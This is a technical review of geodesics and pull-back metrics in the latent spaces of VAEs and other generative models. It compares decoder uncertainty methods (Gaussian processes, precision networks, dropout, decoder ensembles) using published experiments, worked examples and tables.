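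Graph search can find the best path among a finite set. *Mario Plays on a Manifold* (2022), which generates video-game levels, lays a grid over the latent space and removes the points where the metric indicates that levels are likely unplayable. It then searches for the shortest route through the remaining points. A grid with 100 points along each axis has 10,000 points in two dimensions, a million in three and 10²⁰ in ten. Syrota and colleagues consider grids impractical beyond three dimensions.

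Chen, Ferroni and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Approximate Geodesics for Deep Generative Models*, avoid this growth by using encoded data points as the nodes. For Fashion-MNIST, with 20 latent dimensions, they connected each of 2,000 encoded images to its 20 nearest neighbors and weighted each connection by its decoded length. Finding a path then took about 0.02 seconds on average.

They used A*, a search algorithm that guarantees the shortest path in the graph if its estimate of the remaining distance is never too high. As they describe it, their estimate is the decoded length of the straight latent line to the target. That length can exceed the length of the best route through the graph, so the guarantee doesn't hold. The direct distance between the two decoded outputs would never be too high.

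The graph must also be connected. *(Deep) Generative Geodesics* (Kim, Puthawala and colleagues, 2024) builds its graph in the data space, joining points within a chosen radius and assigning greater length to routes through low-density regions. It proves that the path lengths converge to the true distances as the number of points grows and the radius shrinks at a suitable rate. In its two-dimensional illustration, a radius of 0.56 connects all the points, while a radius of 0.4 leaves several pieces with no path between them.

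Paths through a graph of encoded data tend to stay near the data because the graph has few other routes. Hauberg objects that this works around a fault in the metric, since such paths may not be the shortest under any metric.

### How an ordinary decoder fills in a hole

Hauberg demonstrated the fault with data whose correct shortest paths are known. He drew 200 points around a circle, embedded them as a closed curve in 1,000 dimensions and added noise. He gave every model the same two-dimensional codes, so the models differed only in their decoders. The codes lay close to a unit circle, so a geodesic that follows the data should be an arc of that circle.

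Hauberg's first decoder used kernel regression, which predicts an output by combining the training outputs, with weights that depend on how close their codes are. With a Gaussian kernel, the influence of every training point fades with distance, so the prediction far from the data approaches a constant. The Jacobian and the metric then approach zero. He calls such regions "teleports" because crossing them adds almost no length to a path. The geodesics therefore left the data and passed through these regions.

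He then added a linear term to the kernel, so that the decoder extrapolated in a straight line. The decoder's Jacobian becomes constant away from the data, which makes the metric flat there. The geodesics were almost straight and cut across the middle of the circle. An ordinary neural network also gave nearly straight geodesics.

A unit circle shows how large the metric inside must be for the path around the edge to be shorter than the path through the middle. Two opposite points are 2 apart through the middle and π apart around the edge. If the metric inside is c² times its value on the circle, the direct path has length 2c. Going around is shorter only if 2c is greater than π, so c² must exceed (π/2)², or about 2.47. Opposite points require the largest c², while points a quarter of the way around from each other require only about 1.23. For the flat decoder c² is 1, and for a decoder that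 levels off it is less.

More data on the circle wouldn't help, because the hole would still be empty. Where there are no data, a decoder's behavior depends on the assumptions built into its training, which usually favor smooth functions. Adding noise to the codes during training, as a VAE does, approximately penalizes the average size of JᵀJ. This makes the metric small wherever the data don't require it to be large. One could instead favor large derivatives away from the data, but Hauberg argues that this would make the fitted function wiggly and unstable.

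### Letting uncertainty stand in for the hole

Hauberg's solution is to leave the average prediction smooth and include the decoder's uncertainty in the metric. He uses a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Fitting it to data gives every code a mean output and a variance that is small near the data and larger farther away. Its derivatives are also Gaussian, so the Jacobian becomes a random matrix.

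Suppose each row Jⱼ of the Jacobian, one for each of the D output coordinates, has mean mⱼ and covariance Σ. The average of a squared quantity is its squared mean plus its variance. For a row of the Jacobian, this becomes

$$\mathbb E[J_j^\top J_j]=m_j^\top m_j+\Sigma.$$

Adding up all D rows gives the expected metric:

$$\mathbb E[M]=\mathbb E[J]^\top\mathbb E[J]+D\,\Sigma.$$

Hauberg divides the metric by D, so the last term becomes Σ. For the Gaussian kernel θ exp(−α‖z − z′‖²/2), Σ approaches zero where data are dense and approaches αθ times the identity matrix far from the data.

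The mean of this Gaussian process is the same kernel regression that produced the teleports. The first term therefore still vanishes far from the data, and only the covariance term makes paths through empty regions long. With it, Hauberg's geodesics followed approximately circular arcs. This result requires a large enough αθ, dense data and a hole that is wide compared with 1/√α, the distance over which outputs are strongly correlated under the kernel. If the hole is too narrow, the decoder's uncertainty will be low even in the middle.

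Replacing a random metric with its average is reasonable when there are many outputs. Far from the data, with D = 1,000 outputs, each diagonal entry of M typically varies by about 4.5% around its mean. This estimate assumes the outputs vary independently, which is doubtful for neighboring pixels in an image.

Hauberg concludes that uncertainty plays the role of topology, the part of geometry that concerns holes and connections. The latent plane has no hole, so the decoder must output something even for codes inside the circle. High uncertainty there lengthens paths through the region, so the shortest paths go around it as they would around a hole.

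The substitution is only approximate, because a path will still cross an uncertain region if the detour is long enough. If the data fall into separate pieces, every path between them must cross a gap, and the metric affects only where the path crosses. *Geodesic Calculus on Implicitly Defined Latent Manifolds* (2025) notes that such geodesics typically stay only near the data. It instead computes paths using an explicit description of where the encoded data lie in latent space. In one comparison, this method took 4 seconds with ordinary latent distance and 30 seconds with the pull-back metric.

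Hauberg compared each model's geodesics with the true arcs using the correlation between their lengths and the Hausdorff distance, which is the farthest that any point on either curve lies from the other curve.

| Decoder | Correlation of lengths | Average Hausdorff distance |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel regression, Gaussian kernel | 0.843 | 5.44 |
| Kernel regression with linear term | 0.893 | 3.47 |
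| Neural network without variance | 0.975 | 2.83 |
| VAE with ordinary variance network | 0.975 | 2.83 |
| VAE with precision network | 0.983 | 0.79 |
| Gaussian process | 0.997 | 0.86 |

The Hausdorff distances clearly separate the last two models from the rest. An ordinary variance network made no difference, because it interpolates smoothly across the hole just as the mean does. The precision network, which makes the variance grow away from the data, did about as well as the Gaussian process. A chord of a unit circle is never more than 1 away from its arc, so these distances must be on a different scale, and only their relative sizes are informative.

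The correlations are much less useful. Models with nearly straight geodesics scored 0.975, which Hauberg found somewhat surprising, but both lengths were measured under each model's own metric. A model whose paths all went straight through the hole could still score that well, because chord and arc lengths for random pairs of points on a circle have a correlation of 0.98.

Uncertainty also changes what the energy measures. For a curve that moves at constant expected speed, Hauberg shows that

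$$\mathbb E[E]=\frac12\,\mathbb E[L]^2+\frac12\int_0^1\operatorname{var}\!\big(\|\dot\gamma\|\big)\,dt,$$

where ‖γ̇‖ is the speed under the random metric. Minimizing expected energy therefore trades expected length against variance. Suppose one path has an expected length of 3.0 and a speed variance of 2, and another has an expected length of 3.2 and a variance of 0.1. Their expected energies are 5.5 and 5.17, so the longer but more predictable path wins. When the metric is divided by D, the variance term shrinks as the number of outputs grows, and the path with the least expected energy comes close to having the least expected length.

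### Are real latent spaces nearly flat?

Shao and colleagues found less reason to avoid straight lines in latent space. They first trained a VAE on a saddle-shaped surface, where the geodesic between two chosen points was about 35% shorter than the decoded straight line. They then trained VAEs with 32 latent dimensions on celebrity faces and on photographs of house numbers. The geodesics were still shorter, but by much less, and averages and analogies computed along them looked much like those from ordinary arithmetic on latent codes.

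To measure curvature, they tested whether points in ordinary flat space could reproduce the geodesic distances between 400 faces. The calculation gives negative eigenvalues when an exact match is impossible, and these were very small, which suggests little curvature. A surface with no curvature in this sense can still be bent, like a rolled sheet of paper. Straight latent lines also aren't always the shortest paths on a flat surface, because swirled latent coordinates would make them curve. The similarity between the two kinds of path is therefore a separate finding about the coordinates that training happened to produce.

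Their comparison of how well the distances grouped similar images is harder to interpret, because the score, which is higher for tighter groups, also depends on the number of groups. A distance unrelated to the groups would score about 0.752 for faces and 0.902 for house numbers. For faces, geodesic distance scored 0.778 and straight-line distance scored 0.764, so geodesic distance improved on that baseline by about twice as much. For house numbers, geodesic distance scored 0.9025 and straight-line distance scored 0.9021, both barely above the baseline.

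Shao and colleagues caution that they tested only one type of network on two datasets. They also started each search from the straight line, so they could have missed shorter paths far from it. Hauberg's more fundamental objection is that they used only the decoder's mean. On his circle, a smooth mean gave nearly straight paths even though the correct ones were arcs, so he thinks the apparent flatness is most likely an artifact of ignoring uncertainty.

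Later work on faces partly supports Shao and colleagues. In 2025, Syrota and colleagues included uncertainty, using eight decoders and 64 latent dimensions. In their example, the faces along the geodesic and the straight line still looked very similar, although the measured distances differed. Faces may have no large holes between them, as Salmona and colleagues suggested, or the eight decoders may have been too similar to reveal any holes.

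Other datasets show more curvature. Chen and colleagues, who also used only the mean, found that straight lines between items of clothing, and between chairs, crossed more regions where the output changes quickly than their graph paths did. The clothing along the graph paths was almost always recognizable. Michelis and Becker used a two-dimensional VAE trained on four kinds of digit, with a variance that grows away from the data. From random codes, they drew straight lines in the direction in which the output changed fastest, then looked for a shorter curve between the ends of each line. The curves were 10.2% shorter on average. They chose this direction as a worst case, so a typical line could presumably be shortened less.

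Some newer GANs are trained with a penalty on curvature in an intermediate latent space, which encourages straight lines to be the shortest paths (*Discriminating Against Unrealistic Interpolations in Generative Adversarial Networks*, 2022). Near-flatness in these models comes partly from this penalty, so it is weak evidence about the shape of the data.

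## Decoder variance that grows away from the data

A Gaussian process becomes uncertain wherever it has no data nearby, but fitting one to a large dataset takes too much computation. In *Latent Space Oddity*, Arvanitidis and colleagues tried to get a similar effect from an ordinary VAE, whose decoder can already include a network that predicts output variance. They included that variance in the latent space metric. Since the usual variance network gives poor values away from the data, they replaced it with one whose variance always rises there.

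### A metric with two terms

A Gaussian decoder's output is

$$f(z)=\mu(z)+\sigma(z)\odot\varepsilon,$$

where μ is the mean network, σ gives the standard deviation of each output coordinate, ε is standard Gaussian noise and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. If ε stays fixed while z moves, output coordinate j has gradient ∇μⱼ + εⱼ∇σⱼ. This has mean ∇μⱼ and covariance ∇σⱼ∇σⱼᵀ, so the same rule as for the Gaussian process gives the expected metric:

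$$\mathbb E[M]=J_\mu^\top J_\mu+J_\sigma^\top J_\sigma.$$

The second term depends on how fast σ changes, not on how large σ is. If the variance is fixed at one everywhere, the term is zero and the metric is the same as if the decoder had only a mean.

An ordinary variance network helps somewhat, but on Hauberg's circle it predicted low variance all the way across the hole. He compares this to taking precise temperature readings at the Earth's two poles and smoothly interpolating their uncertainty, which would give a very confident prediction for the equator.

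Hauberg also questions the derivation. The derivation treats one random draw of the decoder as a smooth surface, but a VAE adds unrelated noise to the outputs of neighboring codes, so the sampled surface is too jagged to have a Jacobian. He reaches the same formula by stacking μ(z) and σ(z) into one vector, which traces a smooth surface with no randomness. The pull-back metric of that surface is the sum above. On this reading, the metric gives a change in σ the same weight as an equal change in μ.

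### The precision network

Arvanitidis and colleagues model the precision β, which is 1/σ², because it is easy to build a positive function that falls toward zero. Theirs is a radial basis function (RBF) network, a weighted sum of bell curves placed on the data:

$$\beta(z)=Wv(z)+\zeta,\qquad v_k(z)=\exp\!\left(-\lambda_k\|z-c_k\|^2\right).$$

They first train the encoder and the mean network with the variance held constant, since a model that can adjust both may explain a poor reconstruction by raising the variance. Next they encode the training data and run k-means on the codes, which gives the centers cₖ. The bandwidth of each bell curve comes from the average distance d̄ₖ between a center and the codes assigned to it:

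$$\lambda_k=\frac12\left(a\,\bar d_k\right)^{-2}.$$

Finally, they fit the weights W by gradient descent and keep them positive, so that the precision can't become negative.

The constant a scales the widths of all the bell curves together, so a larger a makes the variance start rising farther from the data. The small constant ζ prevents division by zero and caps the standard deviation at 1/√ζ. Most of the experiments used 64 centers and a = 2. Both values were set by hand and affect which paths are shortest under the metric.

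A network with one center, a weight of 100, λ = 1/2 and ζ = 0.0001 shows how this works for a single output.

| Distance from center | Standard deviation | Change in standard deviation per unit of distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 5.5 | 10.9 |
| 5 | 46 | 91 |
| 6 | 99 | 4.5 |
| 7 | 100 | 0.008 |

This output adds the square of the last column to the metric for a step directly away from the center. This contribution peaks at a distance of about 5.1 and is almost zero by 7, where σ has reached its ceiling of 100. The data therefore sit inside a barrier that adds about 100 to a path's length for each output when the path crosses it, but going farther out adds almost nothing more. In a Gaussian process, by contrast, the covariance term levels off at a positive value, so every step away from the data still adds length.

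Dividing ζ by 100 would make the barrier ten times as hard to cross but move its peak only from 5.1 to about 6. The constant a has more effect on the barrier's position. In the example a times d̄ is 1, which puts the peak about five units from the center, so a narrow gap gets little protection. If two such centers are 4 apart, the standard deviation halfway between them is only 0.19, and the variance term adds less than 0.2 per output to the direct path, compared with about 7.5 if they are 8 apart. So whether a path goes around a hole can depend on a as much as on the data.

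Syrota and colleagues object that this variance describes noise in the data, while the method needs it to represent model (epistemic) uncertainty. Fitting W matches the variance to the decoder's errors where there are data, and the bell curves determine it elsewhere. Training on a hundred times as many examples from the same distribution would leave the centers, the bandwidths and the errors about the same, so the variance would hardly change, although epistemic uncertainty should fall.

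They also report that such heuristics tend to fail beyond a handful of latent dimensions, and that distances computed with the precision network varied more between training runs than those computed with an ensemble of decoders. The Gaussian shell may be one reason the heuristics fail in high dimensions. Suppose the codes follow a 50-dimensional standard Gaussian and the network has one center at the origin, with a = 1. A typical code is about 7 from the center. The bell curve's height is 0.61 there and 1 at the origin, so the network's precision is highest in a region with practically no data. Adding centers would help only if there were enough to cover the shell.

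### Clustering, interpolation and held-out images

Arvanitidis and colleagues tested the metric by clustering handwritten digits. They trained a VAE on each of three sets of digits, with 1,000 images per digit. They then divided each set into ten subsets and ran k-means on the codes with two kinds of distance. They scored the clusters by F-measure, which combines precision and recall with respect to the true labels.

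| Digits | Straight-line distance | Riemannian distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 77.6% | 94.3% |
| 3, 4, 7 | 77.8% | 89.5% |
| 5, 6, 9 | 64.9% | 81.1% |

These are large gains, but the comparison doesn't show how much the precision network contributed, because straight-line distance doesn't use the decoder at all. The mean term alone might have separated many of the digits, since the decoded image changes quickly between classes.

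They then interpolated between a 0 and a 1. Along the straight line the image switched abruptly from one digit to the other, while along the geodesic it changed more gradually. A convolutional VAE trained on video frames gave a similar result. Part of this smoothness comes from how the points are spaced. Points along a geodesic are evenly spaced under the metric, so more of them fall where the output changes quickly. Spacing the points on the straight line the same way would also make its transition more gradual.

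Random walks test more directly whether the barrier works. In the latent space of the video model, Arvanitidis and colleagues scaled each random step by the inverse square root of the metric, which makes steps short wherever the metric is large. Over thousands of steps, this walk stayed within the data, while an ordinary random walk drifted away from it. They describe the barrier as a wall that the walk will rarely cross, but the variance term does nothing to bring back a walk that has crossed it.

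They also fitted two mixture models to the latent codes of the digits 0 and 1 and drew 40 samples from each component. The mixture based on Riemannian distance produced good images. The ordinary Gaussian mixture placed several samples where the decoder had no training data, and those images were blurry.

The precision network also improved the likelihood of held-out images. Arvanitidis and colleagues kept the same encoder and mean network and changed only the variance, so this test does isolate the precision network's effect. On the digits 0 and 1, the average log-likelihood rose from −68.25 to −50.34. They estimated the likelihood by decoding 10,000 codes from the prior and averaging the resulting Gaussian densities at each test image.

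The gain must come from Gaussians that cover the test images better, perhaps because the ordinary network made some Gaussians too narrow. The paper's explanation is that the new network puts little density where there are no data, which leaves more for other regions. But every decoded code has the same weight in that average, so widening the irrelevant Gaussians can't make the others higher.

Most of these experiments used small networks. Blanchard and Allassonnière (2026) write in *Learning Directional Randers Geometry for Latent-Space Exploration* that pull-back metrics still need specific calibration and that computing the Jacobians scales very poorly with network size. In their setup, computing geodesics under such a metric required more memory than was available.

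### Training a variance network

Even near the data, ordinary training produces poor variances. Detlefsen, Jørgensen and Hauberg (2019), in *Reliable training and estimation of variance networks*, fitted a noisy curve with one network for the mean and another for the variance. Near the data, the mean was almost perfect but the variance was much too low. The variance also didn't rise outside the data, where the mean was wrong.

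One cause is that estimating a variance takes more local data than estimating a mean. A single observation gives some information about the mean, but none about the variance unless the mean is already known. Training usually uses small random batches, in which many points have no close neighbors. Detlefsen and colleagues instead picked a few random points and filled the batch with their nearest neighbors. They weighted each example by the inverse of its probability of being selected, which keeps the training objective unbiased.

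They also updated the two networks at separate times, so that each variance update treats the mean as known. A single squared error is still a poor estimate of a variance. For Gaussian noise, it falls below the true variance 68% of the time. They therefore had the network output a distribution over possible variances, which turns the Gaussian prediction into a Student t-distribution, which has heavier tails.

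Their last change controls what happens far from the data. If δ is the distance from z to the nearest of a set of centers, the variance becomes

$$\hat\sigma^2(z)=\big(1-\nu(\delta)\big)\,\sigma_\theta^2(z)+\nu(\delta)\,\eta.$$

Here σ_θ² is the learned variance, η is chosen in advance, and ν rises from about 0.001 at a center to 1 far away. Training adjusts the centers and the width of the transition, which leaves less to set by hand than in the precision network. But the variance still levels off, so in the two-term metric it would also form a barrier that fades farther out.

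The combined method had the best test likelihood on 10 of 13 regression datasets. When Detlefsen and colleagues tested the changes separately on four datasets, the local batches and the distribution over variances helped most. Test examples drawn from the same distribution as the training data rarely lie far from that data, so this result isn't evidence against the extrapolation rule.

In VAEs, the method raised the test log-likelihood from 1,915 to 2,018 on MNIST, from 1,481 to 1,567 on Fashion-MNIST and from 1,809 to 1,891 on CIFAR-10. On photographs of house numbers, the rise from 3,606 to 3,614 was within the standard errors over three training runs. In a two-dimensional latent space with crescent-shaped data, the decoder's variance was low on the two crescents and high elsewhere, as intended. Detlefsen and colleagues warn that the method depends on Euclidean distances, which are often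 unreliable in high dimensions.

### Decoders that are not Gaussian

The two-term metric assumes that the decoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation. A decoder for text or for yes-or-no data outputs probabilities instead. Arvanitidis, González-Duque and colleagues (2021), in *Pulling back information geometry*, solved this by measuring how much the whole output distribution changes as the code moves. For a small step Δ,

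$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x|z)\,\|\,p(x|z+\Delta)\big)\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top M(z)\,\Delta,$$

where M is now the Fisher–Rao metric, the standard local measure of distance between probability distributions. The energy of a curve with points γ₀ to γ_T is then approximately

$$E\approx T\sum_{i=0}^{T-1}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x|\gamma_i)\,\|\,p(x|\gamma_{i+1})\big).$$

The same code therefore works for any output distribution whose KL divergence a program can compute or estimate and then differentiate.

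Fisher–Rao distance treats uncertainty differently even when the decoder is Gaussian. Each output contributes

$$\frac{\nabla\mu_j\nabla\mu_j^\top+2\,\nabla\sigma_j\nabla\sigma_j^\top}{\sigma_j^2},$$

so the metric measures changes relative to the noise. In the single-center example, going from σ = 0.1 to σ = 100 now adds √2 ln 1000, or about 9.8, per output. Near the data, where σ is 0.1, changing the mean by one unit adds 10. Crossing the barrier thus costs about as much as one unit of change in the output, compared with 100 units under the two-term metric.

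The decoder must still become uncertain away from the data, and Arvanitidis and colleagues imposed this with a rule much like the one from 2019. As a code moves away from the k-means centers, the rule replaces the learned parameters with those of a very uncertain distribution. For a Gaussian, the standard deviation grows without limit, and for a yes-or-no output, the probability goes to one half. They tuned the number of centers and the width of the transition by hand. Their published settings put the halfway point of the transition about 0.17 to 0.74 latent units from the nearest center.

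They compared four VAEs trained on images of the digit 1, using the old and new metrics with and without a variance that grows away from the data. The growing variance mattered much more than the choice of metric. Both metrics gave sensible paths when the variance grew away from the data.

Arvanitidis and colleagues then tried five output distributions on codes arranged in a circle, using decoders with random, untrained weights. The paths generally followed the circle, but some failed to converge for yes-or-no outputs. They suspect that the decoder was already so uncertain near the data that moving away changed little. The geometry supports this, since moving a probability from 0 to one half covers a Fisher–Rao distance of only π/2, and moving it from 0.4 to one half covers just 0.2. The barrier for such outputs is therefore always limited and can be very low.

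One test used motion-capture data of a person walking. The decoder described the direction of each of 26 bones with a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which is a bell curve on a sphere. The straight line between two random codes produced an implausible movement, while the shortest path under the metric produced meaningful poses. The numerical estimate of the metric was least accurate at the edge of the data, where the barrier is. Some of the estimated matrices there had negative determinants, so they were not valid metrics. Arvanitidis and colleagues say the need for well-calibrated uncertainty is the largest practical obstacle and that principled ways to get it are lacking.

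### Planning robot movements

These paths suit robotics because a person can demonstrate a movement only a limited number of times, and the robot must then adapt it to new positions. In *Learning Riemannian Manifolds for Geodesic Motion Skills*, Beik-Mohammadi, Hauberg and colleagues (2021) trained a VAE with a two-dimensional latent space on demonstrations for a seven-joint arm. Each data point gave the gripper's position and orientation. Decoding a geodesic between two codes point by point gave the robot a path to follow.

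They used an RBF network with 500 centers and a bandwidth set in advance, so that farther from the demonstrations, the position variance rises and the concentration of the orientation distribution falls. Their plot shows that the resulting metric is generally low except at the boundary of the data, as expected from the single-center example.

To plan quickly, they laid a 100 × 100 grid over the latent space and found the shortest route through it, then smoothed the route with a spline. This ran at 100 Hz on an ordinary computer. To avoid an obstacle at position o, they multiplied the metric for gripper positions x by

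$$1+\eta\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-o\|^2}{2r^2}\right),$$

where r is the obstacle's radius and η, a different constant from the one above, sets the strength of the penalty. With η = 99, for example, a step at the obstacle's center counts as ten times its normal length. The planner stores the decoded position of every grid point, so when an obstacle moves it only has to update the nearby connections, and the VAE needs no retraining. The penalty discourages collisions but doesn't rule them out. Removing the grid points near an obstacle would be stricter.

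For the first test, a person demonstrated a grasp with a 90-degree turn by guiding a real arm through it. The geodesics reproduced the turn, but Beik-Mohammadi and colleagues ran them only on a simulated arm because the pandemic had closed their laboratories. The second test was entirely simulated and used three groups of demonstrations in which the arm picked up a can and poured it into a cup. Because the demonstrated paths crossed, a geodesic could start in one group, switch to another and finish at the third group's target, which makes all nine pairings of can and cup possible. In the same simulation, paths also bent around a moving obstacle that no demonstration had included.

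These results are example trajectories, with no success rates or comparisons with other planners. They show the method working with two latent dimensions and demonstrations that cover the task, the conditions in which it should work best. *Reactive Motion Generation on Learned Riemannian Manifolds* (Beik-Mohammadi, Hauberg and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to the arm's joint configuration.

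Targets outside the demonstrations are harder to handle. The encoder may map such a target to a misleading code, and the decoded movement may end in the wrong place even if the path between the codes stays near the data. The 2021 paper acknowledges this problem but does not test it. It suggests, as one remedy, learning a mapping from the old demonstrations to the new conditions and using it to stretch or rotate the learned surface.

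## Ensembles and other estimates of decoder model uncertainty

A precision network's variance rises away from the data because its designers chose its shape in advance. Epistemic uncertainty can instead come from the decoder itself. One finds many decoders that all fit the training data and measures how much their outputs differ at a given code. Bayes' rule determines how much weight each decoder should get. Given training data 𝒟, the decoder weights θ have the posterior density

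$$p(\theta\,|\,\mathcal D)\propto p(\mathcal D\,|\,\theta)\,p(\theta),$$

where p(θ) is a prior over weights, separate from the prior over codes. The epistemic uncertainty at a code z is the variance of the output f_θ(z) over this posterior.

A decoder with a single weight, f(z) = θz, shows how model uncertainty should behave. Suppose there are 100 training codes, all at distance 1 from zero, and the outputs have noise with standard deviation 1. With a flat prior, the posterior standard deviation of θ is 1/√100 = 0.1, so the standard deviation of f(z) is 0.1|z|, which is 0.1 at the training codes and 1 at z = 10. With 10,000 examples, both figures would be ten times smaller, but a precision network's variance would hardly change.

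Real decoders have far too many weights for anyone to compute the posterior exactly, so every practical method approximates it.

### Sampling the weights

Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato (2019), in *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, sampled decoders from an approximate posterior using Markov chain Monte Carlo. Ordinary training moves the weights toward one good setting, whereas their sampler adds momentum and random noise so that the weights keep moving among settings that fit well. Ideally, the sampler visits each setting in proportion to its posterior probability. They discarded the first pass through the training data and saved a copy of the weights after each later pass.

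This takes about as much computation as training an ordinary VAE, but the saved copies must be stored, and each uncertainty estimate requires one decoding per copy. The sampler is a rough approximation because it replaces the true likelihood with the VAE's training objective, which is only a lower bound on it, and estimates gradients from small batches. Copies saved one pass apart may be very similar, and a single run may never reach quite different weights that fit the data equally well. Both problems would make the estimated uncertainty too low.

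To test whether an image is familiar, Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato calculate its likelihood under each of M sampled decoders and divide by the total, which gives shares w₁ to w_M. Their score is

$$D=\frac{1}{\sum_{m=1}^{M}w_m^2}.$$

The score equals M when all the decoders find the image equally likely and approaches 1 when one decoder finds it far more likely than the others do. A low score therefore signals an unfamiliar image. The score is very sensitive to small differences between decoders, because likelihoods multiply across pixels. If one decoder's log-likelihood is higher than the others' by just 0.01 per pixel on a 784-pixel image, its likelihood is about 2,500 times as large, and the score is close to 1.

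They trained on clothing images and tried to distinguish these from handwritten digits. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a random familiar image scores as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one, so guessing gives 0.5. Sampling only the decoder's weights gave 0.904, and sampling the encoder's weights as well gave 0.921. An ordinary VAE's likelihood gave 0.557. When the unfamiliar images were clothing from two categories left out of training, the scores fell to 0.693 and 0.683, probably because these images resemble the training data enough for the sampled decoders to give similar results for many of them.

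The method scores a latent code by decoding several images from it and averaging their scores. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato tested this on 10,000 codes sampled from a Gaussian with variance 10,000 in each coordinate. Nobody knows which codes are unfamiliar, so as a substitute for correct labels they measured how much five clothing classifiers disagreed about each code's decoded images, and labeled the half with the least disagreement as familiar. The decoder score matched these labels better than distance from the Gaussian shell or density under the aggregate posterior did.

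That is weak evidence about validity. The coordinates of these codes are typically about 100 in magnitude, compared with about 1 under the prior, so nearly all the codes labeled familiar were far outside the shell. The labels also reflect only whether the classifiers agree, and classifiers can agree about an image of a distorted shirt.

### Dropout at test time

Dropout switches off a random fraction of a network's units at each training step. All the units are normally on after training, but leaving dropout active and decoding the same code several times gives a range of outputs. Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani interpreted this procedure in 2016 as an approximation to sampling from the posterior. The method needs only one set of weights, and no extra training if the decoder already uses dropout, but each estimate requires several decodings.

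The approximation is crude, because all the sampled decoders are thinned versions of one trained network. Consider an output that adds up unit activations hᵢ with weights vᵢ. If dropout switches off each unit with probability p and scales up the rest to compensate, the output's variance is

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i v_i^2h_i^2.$$

This formula doesn't include the number of training examples, so more data reduces the variance only if it changes the weights or activations, or if someone lowers p to suit the larger dataset. Far from the data, the variance grows or levels off with the activations.

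If dropout switches off different units at each point along a path, the decoded curve jumps even between nearly identical codes, which makes the path hard to measure. Keeping the same units off along the whole path gives one continuous decoder, and repeating this with other sets of units gives several decoders to average over.

Researchers searching for molecules have sampled a decoder's weights to estimate the mutual information between its output and its weights. Others have tried to estimate similar uncertainties for samples from diffusion models.

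### One encoder, several decoders

An ensemble is a set of networks trained on the same task from different random starting weights. Syrota and colleagues gave a VAE one encoder and S decoders. For each small batch of training data, they picked one decoder at random and updated it along with the encoder. They used only one encoder because it isn't part of the generative model and only estimates which codes could have produced an image.

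The shared encoder also gives all the decoders the same latent coordinates. Separately trained VAEs could place the same digit at different codes, and then differences between their outputs at one code would be a poor measure of uncertainty.

Each update takes about as much compute as in an ordinary VAE, but each decoder receives only one in every S updates, so giving every decoder the usual number of updates takes about S times as many steps. The ensemble also requires storing S decoders and running several of them for each estimate. Syrota and colleagues describe the Bayesian interpretation as heuristic, because training S networks to fit the data well does not sample them in proportion to posterior probability.

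In an experiment with a two-dimensional latent space and three kinds of digit, the standard deviation across decoders, averaged over pixels, generally grew with distance from the encoded data. This did not require choosing centers or bandwidths.

### Making disagreement count for more

The natural way to include this uncertainty in a geodesic is to average the pull-back metric over the decoders. In practice, this means decoding neighboring points on the curve with the same decoder, squaring the distance between the outputs and averaging over the ensemble. Syrota and colleagues found that the resulting paths did not follow the data as closely as they had hoped. They suspected that the decoders were too similar because they all train on the same examples, but they changed the curve's energy rather than the examples.

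Take neighboring codes z₁ and z₂. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the mean outputs across the decoders, Σ₁₁ and Σ₂₂ the covariances of the outputs at each code, and Σ₁₂ the covariance between the two codes. The average squared distance is

$$\|\mu_2-\mu_1\|^2+\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_{11}+\Sigma_{22})-2\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_{12}),$$

where tr adds up the diagonal entries, one for each pixel. When the codes are close together, a decoder that makes a pixel too bright at one usually makes it too bright at the other. The last term then nearly cancels the one before it, so large disagreement between decoders may add little to the path's energy.

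Syrota and colleagues dropped the last term. To do this, they draw two decoders independently, θ and θ′, and compare the output of one with the neighboring output of the other:

$$E\approx\frac T2\sum_{i=0}^{T-1}\mathbb E_{\theta,\theta'}\,\|f_\theta(\gamma_{i+1})-f_{\theta'}(\gamma_i)\|^2.$$

Each step now adds the decoders' full disagreement at both of its ends, which can correct a fault in the averaged metric. Suppose that far from the data, half the decoders output a constant 0 for some pixel and the other half a constant 1. Each decoder's Jacobian for that pixel is zero there, so the pixel adds nothing to a path's length under the averaged metric. Under the new energy, it adds an average squared difference of one half at every step.

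The change is still a heuristic, because the result depends on how many points represent the curve. Let u be the variance across decoders, summed over pixels. When the steps are small, the new energy is approximately

$$\frac12\int_0^1\Big\|\frac{d}{dt}\mu(\gamma(t))\Big\|^2dt+T^2\int_0^1u(\gamma(t))\,dt.$$

The first term converges as T increases, but the second keeps growing. Consider a path with a decoded length of 10, constant speed and u = 0.01 throughout. The first term is 50, while the second is 1 with ten steps and 100 with a hundred. The number of steps, which should affect only numerical accuracy, therefore controls how strongly the path avoids uncertainty. Even a curve that stays at a single code has positive energy if the decoders' outputs differ there.

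The new energy also changes where the points fall. The curve that minimizes it moves fastest where the decoders disagree most, because this reduces the time it spends there. Points sampled at equal time intervals are therefore sparsest in that region, even though it most needs checking.

Syrota and colleagues defend the change by noting that in a Gaussian process the covariance between two outputs approaches zero as their codes move apart. That supports dropping the term for large steps, but an accurate geodesic needs small steps, for which the covariance is large. Adding a penalty on u with an explicit weight would be more transparent, and the weight would not depend on the number of points on the curve.

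### How stable the distances are

The main experiment compared the ensemble with a precision network whose variance came from ten bell curves. Syrota and colleagues trained each type of model from 30 random starts and measured geodesic distances between the same 100 pairs of test images each time. For each pair, they computed the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the 30 distances divided by their mean. They then compared the two methods across all pairs with a paired t-test.

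| Dataset | Latent dimensions | t statistic |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, three digits | 2 | −16.8 |
| MNIST, all digits | 2 | −16.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2 | −15.3 |
| MNIST, all digits | 50 | −6.5 |

A negative value means that the ensemble's distances varied less. This claim was the null hypothesis, as in the group's 2025 test, so the reported p-values of 0.999 or 1.000 mean only that the data gave no evidence against it. The large negative t statistics support the claim. With 100 pairs, they correspond to average differences of about 1.5 to 1.7 standard deviations in two dimensions and 0.65 in fifty.

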